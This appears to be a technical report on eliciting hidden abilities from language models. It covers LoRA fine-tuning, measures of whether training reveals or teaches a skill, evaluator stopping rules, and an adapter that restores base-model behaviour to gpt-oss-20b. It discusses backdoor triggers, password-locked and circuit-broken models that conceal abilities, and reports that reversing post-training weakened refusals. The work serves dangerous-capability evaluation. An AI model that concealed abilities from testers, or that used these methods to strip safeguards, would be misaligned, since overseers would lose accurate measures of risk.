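Elicitation usually involves much less data. The largest sets that Greenblatt and colleagues used had 512 demonstrations. If these averaged 500 tokens each, they would contain about 256,000 bits, which would just fit in a rank-16 adapter on a single matrix. When LoRA fails to recover an ability from a few demonstrations, as it did on the locked Mistral models, the cause is probably not a lack of capacity.

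### What supervised and reinforcement learning store

Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity than SFT, because the reward for a whole answer may supply only about one bit, while an SFT example supplies information at every token. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards supplied about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. LoRA with ranks as low as 1 matched full fine-tuning in these experiments, within the noise in the results.

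Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter stores in practice under SFT and reinforcement learning, using the same rank-4 adapter on a small Qwen model. Training on 2,000 addition problems raised the model's accuracy from 77% to about 94% with both methods. To separate memorising from learning to add, they compared how well each adapter encoded the training answers and unseen answers, then subtracted the difference found in adapters trained on other problems. The SFT adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the reinforcement learning adapter about 57.

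In a second task, the researchers planted secrets, such as random two-digit codes, that appeared only in the training answers. The model stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes when trained with SFT, but none when trained with reinforcement learning. It had 1,536 chances to guess each of the most frequent two-digit codes, and at most ten guesses were right. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so reinforcement learning had no correct guess to reward.

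Reinforcement learning can still store answers that the model often produces, as it did with the additions, but in this experiment it added almost no facts that the model could not already guess. This makes it better than SFT for eliciting an ability from a model without teaching it new facts, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

### Intruder dimensions and forgetting

An adapter with plenty of capacity can still damage the model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the damage in the structure of the weight matrices. Any matrix breaks down into a set of directions (singular vectors), each with a strength (its singular value). The directions with the largest values influence the matrix's output most.

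The strongest directions were nearly the same after full fine-tuning as before, but after LoRA some of them were new and almost perpendicular to all the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues called these new directions intruder dimensions. A direction in the tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that match and 0 for perpendicular ones.

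Intruders appeared in Llama-2-7B models at ranks up to at least 256, but a mathematics model with a rank of 2,048 had none. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers reduced the intruders' singular values after training. The model became much better at predicting the kind of text it had seen in pre-training and lost very little of what it had just learned.

Shuttleworth and colleagues confirmed that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. But some choices of α and learning rate made LoRA forget more while barely changing task accuracy, so a user who tests only the target ability would miss the extra forgetting. Intruder dimensions also accumulated when the researchers trained a model on several tasks in turn, so a user who wants to elicit several abilities might do better with a separate adapter for each.

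Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a law for when an intruder appears. Let s be a number that strengthens or weakens a trained adapter, with s = 1 for the adapter as trained. An intruder should appear in a matrix when s exceeds

s* = θ / ((α / r) × σ)

Here σ is the largest singular value of BA. The threshold θ is the strength at which a new direction stands out from the original ones, and it depends only on the singular values of W. Suppose θ is 3 and the adapter's strength, (α/r) × σ, is 2. Then s* is 1.5, so the trained adapter creates no intruder, but doubling its strength would create one.

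The law's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of 9,840 tests of individual matrices across 18 adapters. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices does just as well, at 83%, but this requires measuring the thresholds first and can't show which matrices are at risk. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, the law ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

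The risk varies between models. With rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's layers, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen and Llama models, and 91% of Mistral's. Xie and Alanwar also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. When they doubled the strength of the Mistral adapter, perplexity rose from 9.7 to 9,092. With a rank-16 adapter at four times its trained strength, OLMo-2's perplexity was still 7.5. Xie and Alanwar then used the thresholds to limit the update in each layer, which reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model without harming its performance on the task.

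Intruders may not fully explain forgetting. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) used a broader measure, the share of total singular-value strength in directions that don't closely match an original one. By that measure, every method that learned their tasks well, including ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrices without LoRA, relied mostly on new directions. They also changed LoRA training in a way that considerably reduced forgetting but barely affected this share (97% compared with 96%).

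### Unused rank and failures at high rank

Raising the rank gives an adapter more directions, but training may leave most of them almost unused. Sawada and Goyal measured this with the effective rank, which counts directions according to how evenly the update uses them. An update with two equally strong directions has an effective rank of 2. If one direction has 90% of the strength and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

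On a small Qwen model, an adapter with a rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361, and adapters with higher ranks used a smaller share of their rank. Sawada and Goyal added a term to the training objective that rewards spreading the adapter's update more evenly across its available directions. In the rank-896 adapter, a moderate weight on this term reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.6 to about 14.7 and slightly improved the fit to the training data. They adapted only one of the MLP matrices in each layer, so the benefit may differ for an adapter that covers the whole model.

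In reinforcement learning, a high rank can ruin the run. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 5,399 hard mathematics problems, with the same settings at every rank:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Raising the batch size from 64 to 128 didn't help, and rank 64 then failed too, scoring 8.7%. A second random seed gave nearly the same results. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of 8 raised rank 256's score only to 6.6%.

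Kazakov and Javat note that Thinking Machines Lab saw no such failure at rank 128 when it trained the same base model on a larger set of similar problems. They did not tune the learning rate for each rank, and they acknowledge that doing so could change the rank at which the failure appears. That may not be the full explanation, because they kept α at 32, and with α fixed the best learning rate should hardly depend on the rank. Their set-up may have been close to unstable anyway. Every method they tried failed with a constant learning rate, which Thinking Machines Lab had used successfully, so they had to reduce the rate gradually during training.

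The cause is therefore uncertain, but the low-rank results are reassuring, since rank 1 scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning (77.3%) with the same seed. DoRA and QuanTA, which are more elaborate adapters, reached 84.0% with that seed. Over three seeds they averaged about 75%, compared with 73% for full fine-tuning. Individual runs varied by far more than this difference, so a user has little reason to try them before tuning ordinary LoRA.

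### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

LoRA's tendency to preserve the original model can be a disadvantage when the user wants to remove a behaviour. One example is a backdoor, which is behaviour an attacker has trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. Ordinary full fine-tuning on clean data can partly erase a backdoor, but LoRA often leaves it in place.

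Many researchers have blamed the low rank. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that the update overrides the trigger once its multiplier exceeds

(p / q) × (largest singular value of W / largest singular value of BA)

where p measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's answer, and q measures how much more the update favours the right answer than it responds to the trigger. In the models they examined, the update's largest singular value was far below that of W, so the required multiplier was high. They then strengthened the update and steered it away from the original directions, which made attacks succeed much less often.

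A stronger adapter is more likely to override a trigger but, according to the work on intruder dimensions, also more likely to cause forgetting. No single strength is safe for both, so the user has to test whether the adapter overrides the trigger and whether it causes forgetting.

The evidence so far doesn't show that LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning at unlocking password-locked models. On average, it did no worse on Niyigaba and colleagues' locked Mistral models. Luong and Chen's study might suggest otherwise, since password-locked models also depend on a trigger, but it covered text classification, where the aim was to stop a wrong answer, not to bring out a good one.

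### Choosing rank, placement and learning rate

Rank 16 on every attention and MLP matrix is a reasonable start for eliciting an ability from demonstrations. To estimate how many parameters the adapter needs, the user can count the tokens in the training answers, allow one bit per token, and divide by two bits per parameter. For example, 5,000 answers of 400 tokens come to 2 million bits, which need about 1 million parameters. Even rank 1 on an 8-billion-parameter model provides three times that. Because low ranks did badly on code despite having enough capacity, it is worth repeating the run at rank 64, and at 256 for code if memory allows. If the score doesn't improve, the rank was probably not the problem.

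For reinforcement learning, any rank from 1 to 32 is safer than a higher one. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results with free software, can save new users some set-up work.

The learning rate deserves more of the effort. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), which reviews earlier work on training LoRA, describes it as the setting that matters most across LoRA's variants. Biderman and colleagues recommend trying rates between 0.00001 and 0.0005 and choosing the highest that trains stably. Given the findings on forgetting, the user should also test an unrelated ability at each rate. If two rates bring out the target ability equally well, the one that does less harm to other abilities is better.

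| Wrong choice | Symptom | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Rank too low | Training keeps pace with a higher-rank run at first, then falls behind | Raise the rank fourfold; if α rises with it, halve the learning rate |
| Rank too high in reinforcement learning | Reward stays near zero, although a low-rank run on the same problems improves | Go back to rank 32 or below |
| Attention layers only | Learning is slow even with little data, and a higher rank doesn't fix it | Add the MLP layers |
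| Learning rate too low | The model barely changes from its original behaviour | Use 10 times the full fine-tuning rate, or 15 times for a very short run |
| Learning rate too high | Training error jumps, or the reward suddenly collapses | Divide the rate by three |
| Adapter too strong after training | The target ability appears, but unrelated tests or perplexity get worse | Reduce the adapter's multiplier and test again, which needs no new training |
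| Batch too large | LoRA stays behind full fine-tuning at every rank | Reduce the batch size to about 32 |

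## Judging whether an ability was revealed, taught or absent

A higher score after training does not show whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a working model, but it matters a lot in a safety test. A person with little money and a few examples may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is already in the weights, while teaching the model a new one takes much more data.

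### Training a handful of weights

One way to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it is to train so few weights that training can add very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports experiments that trained a random subset of a model's weights and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and when models were given more computation at test time. For comparison, a rank-1 LoRA adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model trains about 3 million weights.

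A hundred weights of 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is too little to hold a course in algebra, so a model that improves greatly when only a hundred weights are changed must already have had most of what it needed. The argument is weaker for the last part of the gap, because 10,000 weights can hold up to 40 kilobytes, enough for a long list of facts.

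A logistic curve fits the share of the gap recovered against the number of trained weights. Suppose the curve uses the logarithm of the number of weights and passes through 50% at 100 weights and 95% at 10,000. The ratio of recovered to unrecovered gap grows about 4.4-fold with each tenfold increase in weights, so 1,000 weights would recover about 81%. A user who has tried a few sizes could fit such a curve to estimate how much training more weights would add.

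No fixed number of weights separates eliciting from teaching, though. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related method that trains along random directions, each of which changes many weights at once. A small image model needed more directions to sort pictures into 100 classes than into ten, although it had nearly the same number of parameters in both cases. The only language experiment used one tiny model and one task, which is too little to show what a large model would need.

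Training settings also affect the results. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that training a random subset of weights worked on several models, but Llama 2 needed a finer search for the learning rate. Full fine-tuning also did better relative to training a random subset when the training set was larger. If training a handful of weights fails to recover an ability, the cause may be a bad learning rate, so it is worth running the same test on a task the model certainly knows.

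Training only a few weights can still involve a lot of data. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter recovered 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's reasoning performance with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters, but the adapter was trained on roughly 10 million tokens. To find out how much a model learned from its data, we need to measure the information itself.

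### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway and colleagues call their measure of absorbed information excess description length (EDL):

EDL = sum over training examples of (loss before the update − final test loss)

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples and its loss falls from 2.0 bits per example to 0.5. Until the model improves, each example adds 1.5 bits to EDL. If the whole fall happens within the first 10 examples, EDL is at most 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the average excess is 0.75 bits and EDL is about 750 bits. The model starts and finishes at the same loss in both cases, but it needs about 50 times as much information in the second.

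To explain how only fifteen bits can change a model's behaviour so much, Donoway and colleagues describe a model that is uncertain which of its existing skills to use. Given the prompt "What is 2 + 2?", it could reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If eight kinds of reply are equally likely under the model and one example rules out seven of them, that example supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This determines what kind of reply the model gives to every sum, although nobody has taught it any arithmetic.

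When a model has to learn the subject itself, information builds up differently. In one of their toy models, a task consists of separate concepts, and the model learns each concept the first time it sees an example of it. With K concepts, n examples and a saving of Δ bits on each example of a known concept, the expected EDL per example is

EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

The last column below shows the result for 100 concepts and a saving of 1.5 bits. The middle column shows the invented case in which the whole fall takes at most 10 examples.

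| Training examples | Elicited: bits per example | Taught: bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | up to 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | up to 0.015 | 0.15 |

After 10 examples, the model learning from scratch has acquired about a tenth of the concepts and still fails most of the test. From then until about 180 examples, each new example helps more because the training set covers more of the subject. After that, most examples repeat concepts the model already has.

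EDL per example therefore falls from the start when training elicits an ability, but rises before it falls when training teaches one. This difference is visible only if the measurements start with small training sets. Someone who compared only training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples would see EDL per example fall in both cases and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

### Experiments on real models

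*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests these patterns on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example elicited a large part of what a model could do.

Donoway and colleagues preview a companion paper, apparently this one, that tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model called TinyStories-1B. As a control, the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions, which left nothing general to learn. EDL fell to nearly zero, so it does not simply measure how much training took place.

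The most convincing experiment varied whether the model already had the ability. The researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on a task where training had previously looked like teaching. The pattern switched to elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew it was latent without having to infer this from the training curve.

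EDL can also help predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, or about 1 bit per parameter for teaching. They have no theory that explains these thresholds. The threshold is lower for elicitation, but elicitation also involves far fewer bits in total. A 40-million-parameter adapter would reach it at between 400,000 and 4 million bits, compared with 15 bits in the invented case.

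These thresholds are far below the two to four bits per parameter that adapters can memorise, perhaps because an adapter starts to underperform full fine-tuning long before it reaches that capacity. To choose the right threshold, the user has to know whether the training is eliciting an ability or teaching it, since the two thresholds differ by a factor of 10 to 100. For example, a run at 0.5 bits per parameter is well below the threshold for teaching but well above the one for elicitation.

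### When the count is misleading

EDL depends on how the user trains the model. With a learning rate ten times lower, the fall in loss that took 10 examples might take 100, which would raise the maximum EDL from 15 bits to 150. Larger batches also raise EDL, because the model processes a whole batch before it updates. With a batch of 64, the first 64 examples all count at the starting loss, so even an ability that appears after a single update would add 64 × 1.5 = 96 bits. To compare two tasks, a user should use the same small batches and the same method for both, tune the learning rate carefully, and average over several random orders of the examples.

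The calculation also assumes that the training and test examples come from the same source, and that training does not make the model worse on average. If the model memorises the training examples and gets worse at the general task, EDL can be negative. Donoway and colleagues have developed the measure only for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

Answer format causes a more common error. Suppose every training answer begins with the same 20 tokens of set wording, and the model's loss on each of those tokens falls by one bit after a few examples, for a total drop of 20 bits. If the loss on the part of the answer that matters falls by only 2 bits over the next 1,000 examples, the loss curve for the whole answer looks like elicitation even though the model is learning the subject slowly. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself,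 without the set wording, which removes most of this effect.

An average can also hide a narrow ability. If a skill lowers the loss by 5 bits per question but matters for only 2% of the test questions, the average loss falls by just 0.1 bits, so a skill like this needs its own test set.

Teaching a model something new can also produce a small EDL. A random eight-digit code contains about 27 bits. If a model learns the code from a single training answer and can then repeat it, EDL is about 27 bits, hardly more than in the elicitation case above. But the model could not have known the code before, so this is teaching, and the model has learned only that one code. A small EDL is good evidence of a latent ability only if it is small compared with the range of problems that the model can now solve, for example if EDL is 15 bits and the model can now do thousands of different calculations.

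Loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) compares LoRA at rank 32 with full fine-tuning on conversations that follow a multi-step procedure. LoRA reached a lower loss on unseen conversations (0.81 compared with 0.89) but scored lower on task success (2.54 compared with 4.11). The paper attributes the failure to the later turns, where the model has to keep track of what has already happened. Late in training, LoRA's loss on those turns rose from 0.92 to 0.97, while full fine-tuning's fell to 1.00. LoRA's final loss was still slightly lower on those turns, so choosing by final loss would have meant picking the worse model. Any test for latent abilities that relies on loss should therefore also check that the model can complete the task.

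### Training on the model's own answers

Another test doesn't require counting bits. If a model improves as much from training on its own answers as from training on correct ones, it probably learned little from the correct answers.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments of this kind. The researchers gave a base model a few examples, collected its predictions, and used those as the examples in the next round. They also made the predictions logically consistent with one another, and they used no correct labels. Repeated fine-tuning with this method recovered 91% to 99% of the performance gap between the base model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

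That result came from about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training the model on its own labels no longer came close to the improvement from training on correct labels. The researchers think this is probably because the larger runs taught the model something new. If they are right, the difference between the two training runs gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from teaching, and training on the same task can shift from elicitation towards teaching as the training set grows.

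The estimate is rough because a model's own labels may not bring out everything it knows. The data also suited the method, since the right answers were objective and fairly balanced between the options, and no other feature of the text stood out more than the truth. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* also reports that these methods do significantly worse in more realistic settings. A good result with the model's own answers is therefore strong evidence of a latent ability, but a poor result may only mean that the method failed.

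### What to rule out before calling an ability absent

A success shows that the trained or prompted model can do the task, and the question is where the ability came from. A failure is harder to interpret, because almost any fault in the test can produce one. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a tester needs to rule out at least these causes:

- The model, harness or budget differs from the one behind the result that the tester expected.
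- A filter or refusal prevented a real attempt.
- The scoring program rejected correct answers, perhaps because of their format.
- A tool was broken, or the task left out information that the model needed.
- The tester took too few samples to see a rare success.
- The prompts were all variations on one idea.
- The demonstrations were wrong, too few, or from a subject where the model already performed normally.
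- The fine-tuning itself failed, for example because the learning rate was too low or the adapter left out the MLP layers.
- Reinforcement learning never produced a success to reward.
- Something in the model resists the method, as circuit-breaking resists steering.

The tester can check most of these on an easier version of the task. If a model can't write a working program for a hard problem, it should still get full marks for a trivial program submitted through the same harness. A fine-tuning script that can't teach a model to end every answer with a fixed word won't bring out a hidden ability.

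### What sixty failures show

Suppose a tester runs a task 60 times and the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

After 60 failures in a row, the highest success rate that can't be excluded at 95% confidence is about 5%, or 3 divided by the number of runs. At that rate, someone who can make 100 attempts and recognise a correct answer has a better than 99% chance of getting one. So 60 failures may be reassuring if a person will try only once, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who can try all day. Excluding a rate above 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and excluding a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

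The calculation also covers only the conditions tested. If all 60 runs used the same prompt, the 4.9% limit applies to that prompt. If the tester tried 20 prompts three times each, the average success rate across the prompts is probably below about 5%, but any particular prompt might still work up to 63% of the time, since a prompt with that success rate would fail all three runs about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A sensible plan is to try many prompts a few times each, then run the most promising ones many more times.

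Repeated attempts at the same problem give little information about other problems. If sixty runs consist of six attempts at each of ten problems, and the model fails every time, the tester has learned about only ten problems.

### Testing the method on a model with a known ability

Laboratories check a medical test on positive controls, which are samples known to contain the disease. If the test comes back negative on those, its other negative results are unreliable. Locked models can serve as positive controls for elicitation. *The Elicitation Game* used them to compare methods, but a tester can also use them to check a particular team and procedure.

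The tester takes an open model similar in size to the one under test and password-locks an ability close to the suspected one. A second team, without the password, then gets the same time, budget and access that it will have in the real test. Including a few unlocked models helps show whether the team wrongly reports hidden abilities, since even an unlocked model can gain 10 points from one demonstration.

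The results say how much a later failure is worth. Suppose that before the real test the ability seems as likely to be present as absent, and that the procedure finds hidden abilities in 90% of controls. If it then finds nothing, the chance that the ability is present falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and then an elicitation procedure fails to find it. If the procedure finds hidden abilities in half of the controls, the chance falls only to 33%. If it finds them in one in ten, the chance falls only to 47%.

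A handful of controls can't establish a high detection rate. Even if the team unlocks ten out of ten, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and a later failure would then leave a 21% chance that the ability is present. A larger worry is that the controls may be too easy. Fine-tuning that unlocks password-locked models can still fail on a circuit-broken model, so a team that practised only on password locks would trust its negative results too much. Using several kinds of lock helps, although nobody knows which kind is most like the way abilities become hidden by accident in an ordinary model.

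### How much effort evaluators should make

METR's elicitation guidelines, the UK AI Security Institute's protocol and the EU's code of practice all call for a serious effort from testers, but each defines that effort differently.

In its guidelines, METR asks testers to fix spurious failures and rerun the task. The guidelines accompany an example protocol for evaluating risks from autonomous systems, in which METR also tries to avoid being overly conservative. NAAIMES, an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, refers readers to this protocol for tests of AI agents. NAAIMES (2026) notes that agent tests raise extra questions about reliability, harness design, and the sandbox in which the agent works.

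UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mainly describes how to run a good experiment. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, and run a pilot study before the main one. They check that test answers have not leaked into the training data and that the training and test data are similar enough for the result to be meaningful. They also fix glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a test with poor elicitation could make a model seem only as capable as one from the previous generation.

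According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. Examples of these methods include changing the test-time compute, harness, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

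This standard rises over time, since a method that was state of the art in 2025 may not be in 2027. However, the European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

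### When testers may stop

Once a model has clearly shown a dangerous ability, testers don't need a better prompt to know it is there. If the model fails, they can always try another prompt, so they need a rule for when to stop.

METR's distinction between spurious and real failures suggests that testers can stop trying to improve elicitation when none of the remaining failures has an obvious fix. But what counts as obvious depends on the tester. Someone reading GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 transcripts might well have blamed its score on poor reasoning, but OpenAI nearly tripled that score by changing two harness settings.

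UK AISI instructs testers to exhaust prompting techniques, but its outline of the protocol doesn't give a number of techniques or hours. The institute describes some of the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms. It also uses elicitation to model attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing power, which suggests that testers can stop once they have tried at least as hard as the attacker they are modelling.

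Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly compares testers with human users. A failed attempt to elicit an ability is better evidence that users would also fail if the testers' labour and skills match or exceed the users'. If two people fail after a week, a lone amateur may well fail too, but their failure is weak evidence about a well-funded group working for a year. The comparison is harder to make for a model with open weights, because methods keep improving and nobody can recall the model.

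In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues let developers use methods simpler than the state of the art where these can conclusively rule out the risk, and they ask for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. If a model fails even the easy parts of a dangerous task after fine-tuning, a developer might reasonably stop there, although a failure can have many explanations, which makes it hard for a negative result to be conclusive. During development, developers can also run lighter checks, triggered for example by time or by the amount of training compute, without following the full evaluation requirements, but they must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

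Even with these standards, testers still have to choose a rule for when to stop, and they should choose it before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop early when failure is the convenient answer. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering and reporting evaluations in advance. A registered rule might say that the team will stop after three different kinds of method have each added less than two points on a held-out test, provided that the same methods recovered at least 90% of the gap in the locked controls. Others may dispute these thresholds, but they can check whether the team kept to them.

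In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They also think that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. Most claims that a model lacks an ability do seem to rest on poorly justified assumptions, which is a reason to report exactly what the testers did.

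UK AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, which stops colleagues from repeating failed work. A useful negative report includes the model version and type of access, the kinds of prompt and training tried, the number of runs, the highest success rate consistent with the failures, the results on the controls, and the hours and money spent. For example, a team might report that 300 runs with 12 prompts and three fine-tuning runs produced no success, that the same procedure unlocked eight of ten control models, and that the team stopped after 80 hours as planned. This is more informative than "The model cannot do this", which gives readers nothing to check.

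## Restoring base-model behaviour to a post-trained model

Most elicitation work aims at a single ability, such as solving equations or playing chess, but some users of open models want to restore the base model's behaviour as a whole. They can download the base weights if the developer has published them, but otherwise they have to try to reverse the post-training themselves.

### What people want back

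Many of these users want the model to continue a text freely. Given the opening of a court ruling or an angry forum post, a base model continues it, while an assistant tends to comment on the text or offer to help with it.

Base models can also write in many voices. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of human texts with that of matching texts written by language models. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall, and davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did very well. One instruction-tuned model failed completely on some texts, and its versions of them scored almost the same as one another on the benchmark's style scales.

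Some researchers want calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Next-token training encourages this, because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a word comes next 70% of the time, a model that gives it 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.35 bits for a model that gives it 95%.

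Reinforcement learning does not reward calibration in this way. In the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. A well-calibrated probability of 70% then becomes about 95%, although the true frequency is still 70%.

Finally, people who study memorisation want the model to recite text from its pretraining, which an assistant may decline to do.

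### Why prompts often fall short

A document-style prompt can restore a single kind of continuation, as Dynomight's game records did for chess. It is less useful for restoring base behaviour on any text. Users with open weights can leave out the chat template, but the post-trained weights still affect every prediction. A prompt also can't specify how confident the model should be about each next word.

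OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models, but OpenAI did not publish a base version of either. In August 2025, Jack Morris, then a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to get base behaviour from the smaller model. According to VentureBeat (2025), he first tried prompting, which didn't work. After a conversation with John Schulman, he tried a small adapter instead, reasoning that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a low-rank update might be enough to restore the base behaviour.

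### How Morris made gpt-oss-20b-base

Morris trained the model to predict ordinary web text. He took samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and left out the chat template, so the training looked as much like pretraining as possible. His model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers adapted | MLP layers 7, 15 and 23 |
| LoRA rank | 16 |
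| Trainable parameters | 60,162,048, about 0.3% of the model |
| Training | 1,500 steps of 16 samples |
| Maximum sample length | 8,192 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 |

The parameter count is high for three layers partly because gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs. The learning rate is a fifth of the lowest rate that Biderman and colleagues recommend trying for LoRA. Training took four days on eight H200 processors. Morris then merged the adapter into the weights and released the result as a complete model.

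To use the model as a base model, a person puts its start-of-text marker before the prompt and omits the chat template. With the template, the model still works as a reasoning assistant, though Morris expects it to be somewhat worse than the original.

### What the adapter had room to store

An adapter this small can't have relearned what the model knew from pretraining. At the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues' measurements suggest, 60 million parameters can hold:

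60,162,048 × 2 bits ≈ 120 million bits ≈ 15 megabytes

60,162,048 × 3.4 bits ≈ 205 million bits ≈ 26 megabytes

For comparison, the open model Instella was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. At roughly one bit per token, memorising them would take 7.1 trillion bits, or about 890 gigabytes, which is at least 34,000 times what the adapter could hold. If the adapted model can write passable text about physics, web design and Victorian verse, nearly all of that knowledge must already have been in OpenAI's weights.

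The same calculation doesn't rule out that the adapter learned something from its own training data. It was trained on 24,000 samples (VentureBeat puts the number of documents at about 20,000). These samples could contain up to 197 million tokens, so at one bit per token the adapter might have had room for much of the text. In practice, one pass at a very low learning rate would leave little of it memorised. But the adapter could easily have picked up FineWeb's general style and subject matter, and a model that imitates FineWeb is not quite the same as OpenAI's original base model, which probably also learned from books, code and other sources.

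### The evidence that it worked

Morris's sample outputs look like a base model's. When asked for the capital of France, the model continues with more quiz questions. It turns a friendly greeting into the start of a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida. It continues the beginning of a web address with a long string of advertising codes. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it gets the next two lines right, replaces the last word of the verse with an invented one, and then makes up a new verse. Morris chose to publish only a few samples, but an ordinary assistant would be unlikely to produce any of these.

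He also tested whether the model could reproduce excerpts from copyrighted books, and it reproduced three of the six. These are better evidence than the samples, because the 24,000 web pages probably didn't contain all three passages. However, with only six excerpts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 12% to 88%. VentureBeat doesn't report how the original gpt-oss-20b did on the same excerpts, so the test doesn't show how much of this recall the adapter restored.

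The model's refusals were also weaker, but some assistant habits remained. When a prompt is formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes still answers like a polite chatbot. VentureBeat counts this as a trace of OpenAI's post-training. It may be, but a real base model might do the same, because the web contains many chatbot transcripts and a model trained on them should continue a transcript in the assistant's voice. Nobody can tell which habits are left over from post-training without OpenAI's base model to compare against.

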